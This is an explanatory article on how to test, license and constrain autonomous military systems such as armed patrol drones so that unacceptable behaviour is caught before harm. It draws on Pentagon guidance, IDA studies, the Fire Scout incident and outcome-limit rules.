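# Detecting unacceptable behaviour of autonomous military systems before it causes harm

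## How an autonomous military system acts and where it can be stopped

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a task, such as patrolling an area or listening for submarines, without continuous control by an operator. Armed forces want these machines to operate where radio links fail, search areas too large for people to cover, and defend against attacks that arrive faster than a crew can respond. The Israeli Harpy drone could already find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

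The safety problem comes from the system's independence. For a simple machine, designers can list each situation they foresee, pair it with an approved action, and test every entry. Anti-lock brakes, for example, have one sensor, one threshold and one action. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Department of Defense, argued that more capable systems have so many combinations of sensor inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions that testers cannot try even a representative sample. Such a system will therefore eventually meet a situation that nobody tested. Safety then depends on whether a person or another piece of software can recognise that the system is about to do something unacceptable and stop it in time.

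### Which systems count as autonomous weapons

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the debate uses the US Department of Defense's terms from Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select targets and engage them (use force against them) without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. These definitions come from the directive's January 2023 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

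Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who or what chooses the target, and has little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes the two by the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon's software chooses the target after a person activates it. A heat-seeking missile may have elaborate guidance and still be semi-autonomous, because a pilot chose the aircraft it chases. Some autonomous weapons also let an operator watch and halt an attack, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop.

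The same hardware can fall on either side of the line. Anduril, an American arms company, builds a drone called the Altius that can run a whole mission unaided, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. A change of procedure could remove that decision without any change to the aircraft. The line can also be unclear when a person selects a group of targets. A commander might send a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, only for the tanks to scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether drones that then hunt for single tanks are still attacking something that a person selected.

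Many unmanned military systems, such as survey drones, supply trucks and boats that map the seabed, carry no weapon. They can be as autonomous as armed systems, and a driverless truck can kill someone, but the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) nonetheless recommends applying the directive's principles to all of them. Weapons pose a special difficulty because their function is to do harm. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines an accident as harm to people whom nobody intended to harm, or harm at a time or place that nobody intended. When a truck hits a pedestrian, it has plainly done something it should not do, but a weapon performs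 the same physical act whether it destroys the right vehicle or the wrong one.

### One engagement, from camera to impact

For example, a commander might order an armed patrol drone to search a 10 km by 10 km square for military vehicles. The drone flies at 30 metres a second, carries one munition, and has a radio link to an operator that hills or jamming may cut. It is allowed to attack what it finds without human approval, so it is an autonomous weapon system. The operator can watch it and call off an attack only while the link holds.

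The US military developed something close to this imaginary drone in the years after the 1991 Gulf War. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy any target whose signature matched an entry in its approved library. According to CNAS, it passed its tests but never entered service. Defence officials worried about unintended engagements, meaning uses of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. They worried more as the search area or mission length increased.

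The length of a patrol matters because the commander's information ages while the drone flies. The patrol drone needs about five and a half minutes to cross its square once. If its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, it must make twenty passes, which takes nearly two hours. The commander's knowledge of who is in the square was current at launch but is nearly two hours old by the last pass.

Suppose a vehicle comes into view. Sparrow and colleagues divide the machine's internal process into perceiving, reasoning and selecting, but acknowledge that real software does not always separate them.

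Perception begins with raw measurements, here the heat recorded at each point of an infrared image. Software has to determine whether a warm patch is an object, how many objects there are, and what kind they are. The result, such as "one tracked vehicle, 1.5 km ahead, stationary", goes into the world model, a database that describes the surroundings and the drone's own condition. The later steps use only this database, so any mistake in perception carries into them.

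Reasoning uses the database to work out whether the vehicle matches an entry in the target library, whether it is inside the square, whether there are people near it, and where they will be in half a minute. Selection then compares the available actions (attack, circle for another look, fly on, go home) and picks the one that best fits the orders and the drone's remaining fuel.

If the choice is to attack, the drone flies to a release point and drops its munition. Suppose the drone is 500 metres up and carries an unguided bomb. If we ignore air resistance, the bomb falls for about ten seconds and travels about 300 metres forward, so the drone must release it 300 metres short of the vehicle. It reaches that point 40 seconds after the vehicle appeared in the world model at 1.5 km.

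There are three points at which someone or something can still stop this:

- Before launch, the commander can cancel the mission, shrink the square, shorten the search or send a different weapon. This is when the commander has most freedom and knows least about what the drone will actually meet.
- Between launch and release, the operator can call off the attack over the radio link, or software on board can do so. The directive requires something of the kind: a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or ask an operator before going on. Nearly everything there is to know about this particular vehicle arrives during the last 40 seconds of this period.
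- After release, a stop is possible only if the munition itself can receive an order or detect a reason to break off, and can still steer somewhere harmless. The unguided bomb can do none of this.

Some weapons can be stopped later in an attack than others. A loitering munition is an aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles until it dives on a target. Just Security reports that operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American model, had to give up control only at the final dive. Keeping a person involved that long requires a working data link. CNAS notes that a link would have solved the LOCAAS problem but would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack. If the link fails in flight, only the onboard software can stop the attack.

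### Three sources of unacceptable behaviour

Unacceptable behaviour is conduct that the commander, the law or the safety rules would forbid. It can occur whether or not any part of the machine has broken.

A component may fail. The drone's satellite-navigation receiver develops a fault, and the position it reports drifts two kilometres from the drone's true position. The drone crosses the edge of its square and attacks a friendly vehicle in the next sector.

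A system may also follow a faulty specification exactly. Suppose the people who compiled the target library described a military vehicle as anything on tracks that weighs more than ten tonnes. The drone finds an excavator clearing a ditch, matches it correctly to that description and destroys it. Faulty specifications are common enough that the Department of Defense guidebook lists overly broad, overly narrow, incomplete or inconsistent requirements among the main difficulties of testing autonomy.

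A sensible rule can also fail in a situation that its authors did not foresee. Suppose the library is accurate and contains an armoured personnel carrier that only the enemy uses. The rule allows an attack on any such carrier inside the square. But the crew abandoned one during the night, and villagers are now using it to drive wounded people to a hospital. UNIDIR's examples of what can make an autonomous weapon fail include this sort of change, in which the context for using force shifts after launch.

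The carrier could also be called a faulty specification, since a better rule would have mentioned captured and abandoned vehicles, so the boundary is not sharp. The practical difference is that a reviewer would have thought of the excavator before launch by asking what else runs on tracks and weighs more than ten tonnes. The villagers' carrier seems obvious mainly in hindsight, and there are countless other cases that nobody has thought of yet.

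Only the navigation fault looks like a malfunction from outside. The machine has departed from its design, and this leaves traces. The receiver's readings conflict with those of the motion sensors, the ground below does not match the map, and an operator with a second source of position data can see that the aircraft is on the wrong side of a line, although a slow drift can be mistaken for wind. In the cases of the excavator and the carrier, every part works. The flight is steady, the image is sharp, the match with the library is close and the bomb hits what the drone aimed at. To an observer watching the aircraft, the attack would look correct, because what makes it wrong is a fact about the people on the ground or about what the commander wanted.

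Road accidents show that a vehicle's outward behaviour can mislead observers about why it crashed. Sparrow and colleagues discussed two crashes in which a Tesla on its "autopilot" setting ran into a stationary fire truck at 60 miles an hour. The car's radar gave so many false alarms for stationary objects that its designers had made the system ignore them and left the driver to avoid real ones. Writing before accident investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues thought the system had probably behaved as intended, although the crashes looked like sensor failures. They also set out several possible explanations for why an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software might have taken the pedestrian for a plastic bag, misjudged the person's position on the road, predicted that the person would be clear in time, or recognised the danger and left the braking to the safety driver. A bystander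 could not tell which explanation was right. Finding out requires a record of the car's world model, and a monitor meant to catch such errors as they happen may need access to the same information.

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of failure, which UNIDIR adopts, covers malfunctions and coding errors but also "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A weapon can therefore "fail" under this definition even when all its parts work correctly, so calling an event a failure can obscure what went wrong.

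### What it takes to intervene early

To stop the drone before it does harm, four things have to be in place.

Detection requires a standard of what is unacceptable that a person or a program can apply during the flight. The edge of the square is a good standard because it consists of coordinates. "Do not attack civilians" is a much better statement of what everyone wants, but no computer can check it until somebody translates it into things a camera can measure. The excavator was destroyed because the rule was translated badly.

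An autonomous system can be stopped before it causes harm only if a signal comes first. A drone heading for the boundary gives such a signal, as long as the monitor does not take the drone's position from the same faulty receiver. At 600 metres from the line, 20 seconds remain. The excavator produces no signal in the drone's own records, because those records agree with the library. A 2023 declaration on military AI, endorsed by 58 states, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, according to the Department of Defense guidebook's summary. If a drone carries a single munition, the explosion could be the first visible sign of unintended behaviour.

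Even a perfectly accurate alarm cannot protect the people below if it sounds as the bomb leaves the aircraft. The signal must be noticed and judged, and an order sent and carried out, within the 40 seconds between identification and release.

There must also be a safer action to switch to. The patrol drone can hold its fire, turn away and go home, although it then misses a target. A warship's air-defence system has no similarly safe option during a missile attack, because the ship's crew may die if it holds fire.

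The boundary crossing can meet all four conditions. In the case of the villagers' carrier, there is enough time and a safer action is available, but there may be no usable signal, and the standard written into the drone permits the attack.

There are five main approaches to the problem. Testing before deployment aims to find dangerous situations and approve a response to each. Outcome constraints limit what a system may bring about, such as where and how often it may strike, regardless of its reasoning. Runtime assurance adds an automatic monitor that can override the system before it breaks a limit, usually by handing control to a simple, well-verified fallback controller. Human supervisors watch the system and stop it when they judge that it is going wrong. Such supervision did not prevent Patriot air-defence batteries from shooting down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of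 Iraq. Fielding rules determine which weapons a military may use, and for what, when nobody can fully predict how they will behave.

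## Testing and approving responses before deployment

The most direct way to control an autonomous system is to decide how it will behave before deployment. Engineers list the situations they expect, commanders and lawyers approve an action for each, and testers check that the system carries it out. The resulting list of situations and approved actions is called a catalogue of responses.

People can review a catalogue of responses while nobody is in danger. A lawyer can object to an entry, or a pilot can point out that it sends the aircraft into a valley with no radio reception. They have weeks to do this, whereas the patrol drone's operator has 40 seconds. An approved entry also lets other people plan. For example, an air traffic controller can keep aircraft away from a drone's route home only if that route is already fixed.

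The method has a good record with machines that have few inputs. Sparrow and colleagues wanted new test methods for complex systems, but they accepted that ordinary testing is enough for anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parking. They also expected some military programmes to add only this modest kind of autonomy, so the old methods would still work for those programmes.

A catalogue doesn't need a separate entry for every possible situation. A radio link can fail because of hills, jamming, a broken antenna or a power cut at the ground station, in any weather and at any hour. A single entry for "the radio link has failed" can cover all these cases if the machine can detect the failure reliably and the response is tolerable in almost all of them.

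### A catalogue for a lost link

Planning for lost link, the loss of communication between an unmanned system and its operator, is a good example of this method. The FAA's *N 8900.227* (2013), a notice on unmanned aircraft from the US civil aviation regulator, set out the lost-link procedures that operators had to agree with air traffic control before flying. These had to cover at least the aircraft's route, its use of its transponder (the radio device that identifies it to controllers), the points where it would circle, how people would communicate, and where to bring the aircraft down if nobody could recover it. The stated purpose was to keep flights predictable, so the programmed route had to avoid unexpected turns and changes of altitude. If the link stayed down past an agreed time, the aircraft could land itself, try another circling point or fly to a termination point.

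A cautious commander might approve something similar for the armed patrol drone:

| Situation | Approved response |
|---|---|
| No link for 10 seconds | Hold fire and circle |
| No link for 5 minutes | Fly home by the agreed route |
| No link, and too little fuel to get home | Land at the nearest agreed site |
| No link, and no agreed site within reach | Come down at an agreed termination point |

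Ordinary drones have similar lists of responses. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, the user sets how long the aircraft waits after losing its data link and what it does next. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* gives the options as hold position, return, land, switch off the motors or terminate the flight. The user can also disable the response.

Two entries may apply at once and specify different actions. Under the rule in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the drone takes the more severe action, so if one failure triggers a return and another triggers a landing, it lands. Designers therefore don't have to write an entry for every combination of failures, but the more severe action is not always the safer one. An armed drone that lands immediately may come down among people who would take its munition, when it could have flown home.

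### The Fire Scout incident

A sensible planned response can also fail because the machine does not carry it out. On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was on a test flight from Patuxent River, a naval air station in Maryland, when its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy had programmed the aircraft to return to base if it lost contact. Instead, it flew north-west, away from the base and into the restricted airspace around Washington.

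The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that a Navy captain told Aviation Week the Fire Scout had flown 23 miles on this course. When it was about 40 miles from the city, its operators regained control by switching to another ground station. This took about 20 minutes according to a Navy spokesman in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, but more than half an hour according to Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010). The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts.

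The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures, and wrote a fix for it. The Register reports that the software error combined with a user's action. In AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, another Navy spokesman said the programmed return "did not happen as planned".

"Return to base" was an acceptable response, and a review of the catalogue would have rightly approved it. Testing could have exposed the flaw, but only if the testers had cut the link under the conditions that triggered it. If they had cut the link only at routine moments, the system might have returned correctly every time.

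The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomy recommends failure path testing for flaws of this kind. Testers deliberately give a system invalid inputs, make user errors, cut its network connection and restrict its memory, then check whether it recovers or fails safely. The guidebook adds that complex systems have so many paths to failure that mapping them all is difficult.

### Systems that compose their own actions

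The Fire Scout departed from an approved response, but more capable systems often have no approved response because they work out their actions as they go. Sparrow and colleagues made this their central argument in 2018, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation that advises the Pentagon. The other studies of testing discussed below also come from IDA, so agreement among them counts for less than agreement among independent groups would.

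When a patrol drone needs a clearer view of a vehicle parked behind a barn, its software plans a flight path based on the wind, terrain, remaining fuel and known air defences. That exact path has probably never been planned before. Reviewers can approve only the planning software in advance, not the path, and to do that they must judge how the software will behave in all the conditions it might operate in.

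This problem is called state-space explosion. The possible situations multiply until testers can neither list them nor sample them adequately. Opinion pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand interviews because they know roughly how the population divides by age and region. Testers could sample the drone's situations in the same way if they knew how often it would meet each kind. They would need to know, for example, what share of the tracked vehicles in some future war zone will be farm machinery, and how many enemy carriers will have changed hands overnight. Sparrow and colleagues argued that these frequencies are likely to be unknown even without an adversary. An enemy makes matters worse by seeking out the situations that the drone handles badly.

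A system's results in one test may also be a poor guide to its results in the next. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) contrasted this with aircraft testing. Because engineers understand aerodynamics, they can test a new aeroplane near the limits of the conditions in which it can fly safely and conclude that it is safe within them. But with a trained decision system, nobody may know which features of the world determine its choices. Porter and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car trained where the edge of the road usually coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car seems to detect road edges perfectly, but it has learned to detect the rise, so when the road runs beside a cliff it drives off the edge.

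More tests on kerbed roads would only have strengthened the testers' false belief. Porter and colleagues therefore wanted testers to look for behaviour they had failed to predict, even when it was good, because a wrong prediction shows that they have misunderstood how the system decides. Commanders can plan around a drone that reliably fails in fog, but not around one whose behaviour its own testers can't predict.

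Replacing the trained software with explicit rules does not necessarily help. Somebody must then check that the rules cover every situation the system may encounter, and Porter and colleagues warned that this soon becomes more than people can evaluate. Contracts can also limit testing. The researchers reported several cases in which a manufacturer's proprietary claims had kept testers from examining software they could otherwise have understood.

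### How many tests it would take

If testers describe the patrol drone's surroundings by twenty conditions, such as cloud, wind, sun angle, type of vehicle and number of bystanders, and each condition can take five values, there are 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, combinations. A computer that simulates a million flights a second would need about three years to try them all. Adding one more condition with five values would raise that to about fifteen years.

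Twenty conditions is a modest number. The Pentagon's guidebook, published in September 2025, lists ten for weather alone, plus terrain, bystanders, wildlife, friendly forces and the enemy. According to the guidebook, the total for a real system could easily reach "billions to trillions of combinations".

The estimate of three years for exhaustive testing, which a faster machine would cut to weeks, counts only one set of conditions per flight. If every condition can change once during the flight, each of the 9.5 × 10^13 starting points can lead to any of the 9.5 × 10^13 later ones. That gives about 9 × 10^27 cases, which would take the original computer about 290 trillion years to test.

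Testing also needs a way to judge the results. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) calls this a normative oracle, which combines an answer key, a grader and a score. Judging a result is easier than choosing an action, because the oracle has hindsight. For example, it is hard to choose a good path across rough ground, but easy to see that getting stuck is a bad result. The answer key must not repeat the designers' mistakes, however. If it were built on the faulty target library, it would mark the attack on the excavator as a success, however many times the simulation ran.

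If testers cannot try everything, they can try to show statistically that failures are rare. Suppose the drone has a probability *p* of doing something unacceptable on any one patrol, and that patrols are independent. The chance of *n* patrols without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this chance is below 5% and the testers still see *n* clean patrols, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is lower than *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* shows that this upper limit is about 3/*n* when *p* is small.

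If a drone flies 300 patrols without a failure, this shows that its failure rate is below about one in a hundred. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 such patrols, and below one in a million takes three million. At two hours a patrol, a hundred drones flying day and night would need almost seven years to complete three million. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million patrols. If engineers then fixed the fault, the drone would have new software and, strictly speaking, the count would start again.

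The Fire Scout fleet had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident before August 2010. If the hours are treated as independent trials, the same rule shows that this record was compatible with roughly one such incident every 330 hours. Even this figure overstates the evidence for the programmed return's reliability, because the link was presumably working in most of those hours and the programmed return was not being tested.

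Armed forces accept risks that they cannot measure by testing. Sparrow and colleagues noted that the military fields explosives and similar materials after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, or one in ten million, although no feasible test could confirm so low a figure. This is a fair precedent, but the analysis of an explosive can draw on well-understood physics and chemistry, whereas no comparable theory predicts when a trained image classifier will mistake one vehicle for another.

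A commander might also accept a weaker standard than one failure in a million. If the drones will make only a few hundred attacks in a campaign, one failure in a thousand could be acceptable, and the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support that standard are feasible. The trials must also reflect the real conditions of use in roughly their real proportions, which is harder to achieve. Three thousand faultless patrols over an empty desert provide very little evidence of how the drones will behave over a valley full of refugees.

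### Choosing a smaller set of tests

Testers can reduce the number of tests in several ways. One is to cover every pair of values instead of every whole combination. Many software faults need only two or three conditions to coincide, such as low sun and a wet road, so testers can choose tests in which each pair of values appears at least once. The twenty conditions make 190 pairs of conditions, each with 25 possible pairs of values, or 4,750 pairs of values in all. Each test contains one value of every condition, so it covers 190 of them. A few dozen well-chosen tests can therefore cover every pair, and a few hundred can cover every triple.

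That is far fewer than 9.5 × 10^13. It would find many ordinary faults but miss a failure that needs four conditions together. The attack on the villagers' carrier is arguably such a failure, since it depends on the vehicle's model, its abandonment, its new users and their errand. To catch it, testers would also have had to include "who is inside" in their list of conditions. The guidebook lists failing to identify the relevant conditions early as one thing that makes good coverage harder to achieve.

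American defence regulations require a statistical approach to choosing tests. This approach includes design of experiments, in which testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan and estimate the effect of each. The guidebook recommends this technique for exploring large numbers of situations with fewer tests. Sparrow and colleagues thought that autonomous systems respond too irregularly for it to guarantee adequate coverage. Both positions can be right, since the technique may make testing much more efficient even if testers cannot use it to determine when they have tested enough.

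The guidebook says that adequate testing should cover a "comprehensive and thorough" sample of conditions, but it sets no number. It warns against substituting code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that ran during testing. The patrol drone may run the same instructions whether the vehicle in front of it is a tank or an ambulance. The guidebook also lists fifteen methods that can help with gaps in test coverage. Two of them, post-acceptance testing and runtime assurance, deal with systems already in service or in operation, so the Pentagon evidently does not expect testing before deployment to close the gaps alone.

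### Searching for failures and proving their absence

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. A search program runs a simulated patrol and calculates how close the system came to causing harm, for instance by measuring the distance between a bomb's impact and the nearest civilian. It then repeatedly makes small changes to the conditions and reruns the patrol, keeping the changes that made the outcome worse. The distance might shrink from 400 metres to 250, then to 90, then to zero. This method can find a failure in a few thousand runs that random sampling would take billions to find.

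The guidebook recommends two techniques of this kind. Outlier search picks out results that lie far from the rest. Boundary testing looks for points where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour, such as the amount of haze at which the drone starts to confuse trucks with tanks. Both help testers choose what to test in their few expensive live flights. Sparrow and colleagues called efficient searching one key to the problem but doubted it would be enough.

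Search can even expose a faulty specification. If the simulation contains excavators, and the score counts their drivers as civilians however the target library classifies them, the program will soon steer the drone towards an excavator. But search cannot find situations the simulation leaves out, so it will miss villagers driving captured vehicles if the programmers never modelled them.

A failure that testers can reproduce with the real aircraft is conclusive. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, because the program selects conditions for their difficulty, regardless of how often they occur. The 3/*n* rule therefore does not apply, and a million runs without a failure do not establish a failure rate of at most three in a million.

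All of this depends on the simulator, and the guidebook is inconsistent about what simulation can do. At one point it says simulation offers a way to "address all operational conditions and edge cases". Elsewhere it warns that simulated environments may not capture the complexity of the real world and that relying on them too heavily may lead to surprises in use, and it says simulation should complement live testing, not replace it. The warnings are better founded, because a simulator contains only what its programmers knew about the world, and the situations of most concern are the ones nobody thought of.

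*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) describes formal methods, with which developers specify a property and prove mathematically that the software always has it. One of the paper's examples is that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is still rotating. A proof of this covers every state of the program, including states that no tester would have tried.

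Haugh and colleagues listed three constraints: the techniques work only up to a certain size of program, they cannot establish every property that users want, and any change to the system may invalidate the proof. A proof also covers only the property as written. Developers might prove that the patrol drone never releases its bomb unless its *reported* position is inside the square. That proof would remain valid even if a faulty receiver reported a position inside the square while the drone was two kilometres outside it.

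### Arguing from mixed evidence

No single method is sufficient, so safety engineers combine several in an assurance case. This is a written argument that a system is safe for a particular use, supported by evidence that reviewers can inspect. Engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to check.

For the patrol drone, one claim might be that it will not attack outside its square. This would follow if the drone always measured its position to within 50 metres, if its software never released a bomb when that position was outside the line, and if the drone detected when its receiver was wrong. Test flights could support the first condition, a formal proof the second, and simulated receiver faults the third. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail, such as a slow drift in the measured position that resembles the effect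 of wind. The developers must answer each defeater with more evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim.

Tate and colleagues trace the approach to safety engineering in aviation, medicine and civil engineering. In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended this kind of certification for critical software. Its main advantage over a bare pass mark is that it exposes assumptions. If the argument states that "the target library describes only military vehicles", a reviewer is more likely to ask whether the descriptions also fit excavators than if the assumption stays in a computer file.

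Assurance cases are slow and expensive to produce, and the guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to work out how much confidence a finished one deserves. There is no agreed way to combine ten pieces of moderately good evidence into a probability. The argument also covers only the defeaters that somebody proposed, and reviewers are likely to think of excavators but much less likely to think of the villagers.

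### Licences for limited conditions

Tate and colleagues went further and proposed that how widely a system may operate should depend on the evidence. They called this evidence-based licensure and compared it to a driving licence. A driver who passes the test in a car is not licensed to drive a bus, and passing gives enough confidence to let the driver use a car without proving that they will never crash.

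Their example was a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Suppose tests show that its main weakness is high winds, which push it off course and distort its speed estimates, so it might hit trees or power lines. The authority could first license it for light winds over flat ground. With more evidence, it could extend the licence to either stronger winds or obstructed ground, but not both together, and only later to general use. This reduces the testing needed, since testers have to cover only the conditions on the licence.

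The guidebook describes a similar idea called task-based certification. Testers approve a system for one task at a time, much as recruits are approved in training, and withhold approval for tasks on which it has not been shown to be trustworthy.

Porter and colleagues suggested a way to widen a licence safely, modelled on how hospital doctors are trained. The military would field the least risky function first, under supervision, and have the system record what it would have done with riskier ones. The patrol drone could spend a year on unarmed surveillance flights and log every attack it would have made, while analysts established what each vehicle really was. This reply deals with the sampling problem more directly than the others because the trials come from actual operations. Three thousand correct decisions from these flights would be much stronger evidence than three thousand from a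 simulator. But they would still come from last year's conditions, and people on the ground may behave differently once the drones start to shoot.

The comparison with drivers has a weakness. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because the learner is human and presumably knows, without being tested, that a cliff is dangerous. Porter and colleagues warned against assuming that a machine shares this common sense. The same short test may therefore justify very little trust in a machine that passes it equally well.

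Even in the safety field, Tate and colleagues found few concrete methods for building the arguments or for combining licences for separate parts into one for the whole system. A design change could also invalidate the existing evidence, so engineers would have to renew the licence as well as make the change. For a drone that receives regular software updates, this could become a permanent expense.

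Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, argued that certifiers could trust a system even in untested situations, provided that it consistently acted for the right reasons. When a vehicle hits a tree, testers would need to learn whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, did not know that trees are solid, planned a bad path or chose the tree to avoid something worse. That requires a record of the system's internal reasoning, which is difficult to produce. Checking the system's reasons would help with the self-driving car at the cliff, since the record might show that it was following the rise in the ground. It would not protect the villagers, because the drone attacks the enemy carrier for being inside its square, which is exactly the reason that the designers approved.

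Users also tend to find uses for a system that its licence doesn't cover. The guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. It suggests that autonomous systems will probably need similar adaptation. A strict licence would rule out the new use until there was new evidence, and a commander may not be willing to wait for that during a war.

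A licence works only if somebody or something detects when the system leaves the conditions it covers. This is easy for wind, because the drone can estimate the wind in flight and turn back when it exceeds the limit. But a licence to operate "where no civilians use military vehicles" may be valid at launch and void an hour later, with nothing on board to detect the change.

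## Limits on outcomes: where, when, against what and how much

A licence restricts the conditions in which a system may operate. Designers can also restrict the effects it may have and leave open how it responds within those limits. For the patrol drone, one outcome constraint would be "no bomb may land outside the square". The drone's software could still choose any route, altitude or target, but it could not release a bomb that would land outside the square.

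Unlike a catalogue entry, which covers only foreseen situations, an outcome constraint applies to the proposed action whatever situation produced it. To enforce the limit on area, the drone has to calculate where the bomb would land and check whether that point is inside the square. This check works the same way whether the software proposed the attack because of fog, an enemy decoy, a coding error or something nobody has ever seen. It uses only a few numbers, such as position, altitude, speed and wind, so testers can examine it far more thoroughly than they can examine the software that chooses targets.

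The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, aims to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. Testing mainly reduces the probability, and outcome constraints mainly reduce the consequences. However, anything inside the limits remains possible, as with the excavator, which was inside the square.

### Kinds of limit

When people activate an autonomous weapon, they don't know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. This is the central problem in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The study recommended limits on the weapon's targets, area, operating time and effects, along with human supervision and controls on the surroundings.

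Limits on area and duration depend on each other. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to an enemy ship's estimated position. According to CNAS, if it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. The same reasoning applies to civilians who might enter the drone's square. If cars in the region travel at 60 km an hour, a two-hour patrol could encounter anybody who was within 120 km at launch. A 15-minute patrol could encounter only people within 15 km, and a commander has a much better chance of knowing who they are. But the drone can search only about 13.5 square kilometres in 15 minutes, so each side of the square would have to be less than 4 km.

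Limits on target type can be very effective in the right place. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The same targeting software would have been much more dangerous in waters that civilian submersibles used.

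A limit on the number of munitions can be physical. The patrol drone carries one bomb, so no software error can make it drop two. Such caps also limit the total harm a faulty fleet can do before anyone intervenes.

Commanders can also list protected places, such as hospitals, and forbid strikes within a set distance of them. They can sometimes restrict the weapon to areas where no civilians live, or keep people out of the area during the operation. Finally, they can set conditions that must hold at the moment of release, for example that nobody is standing near the target.

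### The patrol drone's limits as logical conditions

A commander might combine these limits into a single rule:

Release → A ∧ T ∧ N ∧ P ∧ V ∧ B ∧ S

The arrow means "only if" and ∧ means "and", so the drone may release its bomb only if all seven conditions hold. The distances and the score below are illustrative.

| Condition | Requirement at the moment of release | What the drone uses to check it |
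|---|---|---|
| A: area | The bomb will land inside the square, at least 150 m from the edge | Position, altitude, speed and wind |
| T: time | No more than two hours have passed since launch | Clock |
| N: number | The drone has not released a bomb on this mission | Sensor on the bomb rack |
| P: places | The bomb will land at least 500 m from every listed hospital and school | Same data as A, plus a stored list |
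| V: vehicle | The vehicle matches a library entry with a score of at least 0.95 | Interpretation of the infrared image |
| B: bystanders | Nobody is within 200 m of the impact point | Interpretation of the infrared image |
| S: surrender | Nobody in or beside the vehicle is surrendering | Interpretation of the infrared image |

If the drone cannot evaluate a condition, it treats that condition as false. A dead receiver or a fogged lens therefore prevents an attack.

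The drone can check the time and the number of munitions very reliably. Checking the area condition also takes only measurement and arithmetic, but the rule must require the predicted point of impact to be inside the square. The bomb travels 300 metres forward as it falls, so if only the drone had to be inside, a drone flying outwards could release the bomb 100 metres before the boundary and hit something 200 metres beyond it.

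The margin of 150 metres allows for errors of up to 50 metres in the drone's position and 100 metres in the bomb's fall. It reduces the area open to attack only slightly, from 100 to about 94 square kilometres. It would not help against a navigation error of two kilometres.

The condition on protected places relies on equally accurate distance calculations, but it covers only the places on its list. If doctors opened a field hospital yesterday and nobody added it to the list, the condition will not stop the drone from bombing the hospital.

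No instrument measures the conditions on vehicles, bystanders and surrender. The software has to infer them from the infrared image, which may not show someone under a roof. Errors in that inference can make the rule fail even when its logic is correct.

In the excavator's case, the area, time, number and places would all be acceptable. The vehicle would match the faulty library, and the driver would be hidden inside the cab. All seven checks would pass, and the drone would attack. The conditions it can measure reliably would still limit the harm to one bomb, inside one square, within two hours.

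### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the best-known attempt to write the laws of war as conditions like these, with funding from the US Army Research Office. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor is a program between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

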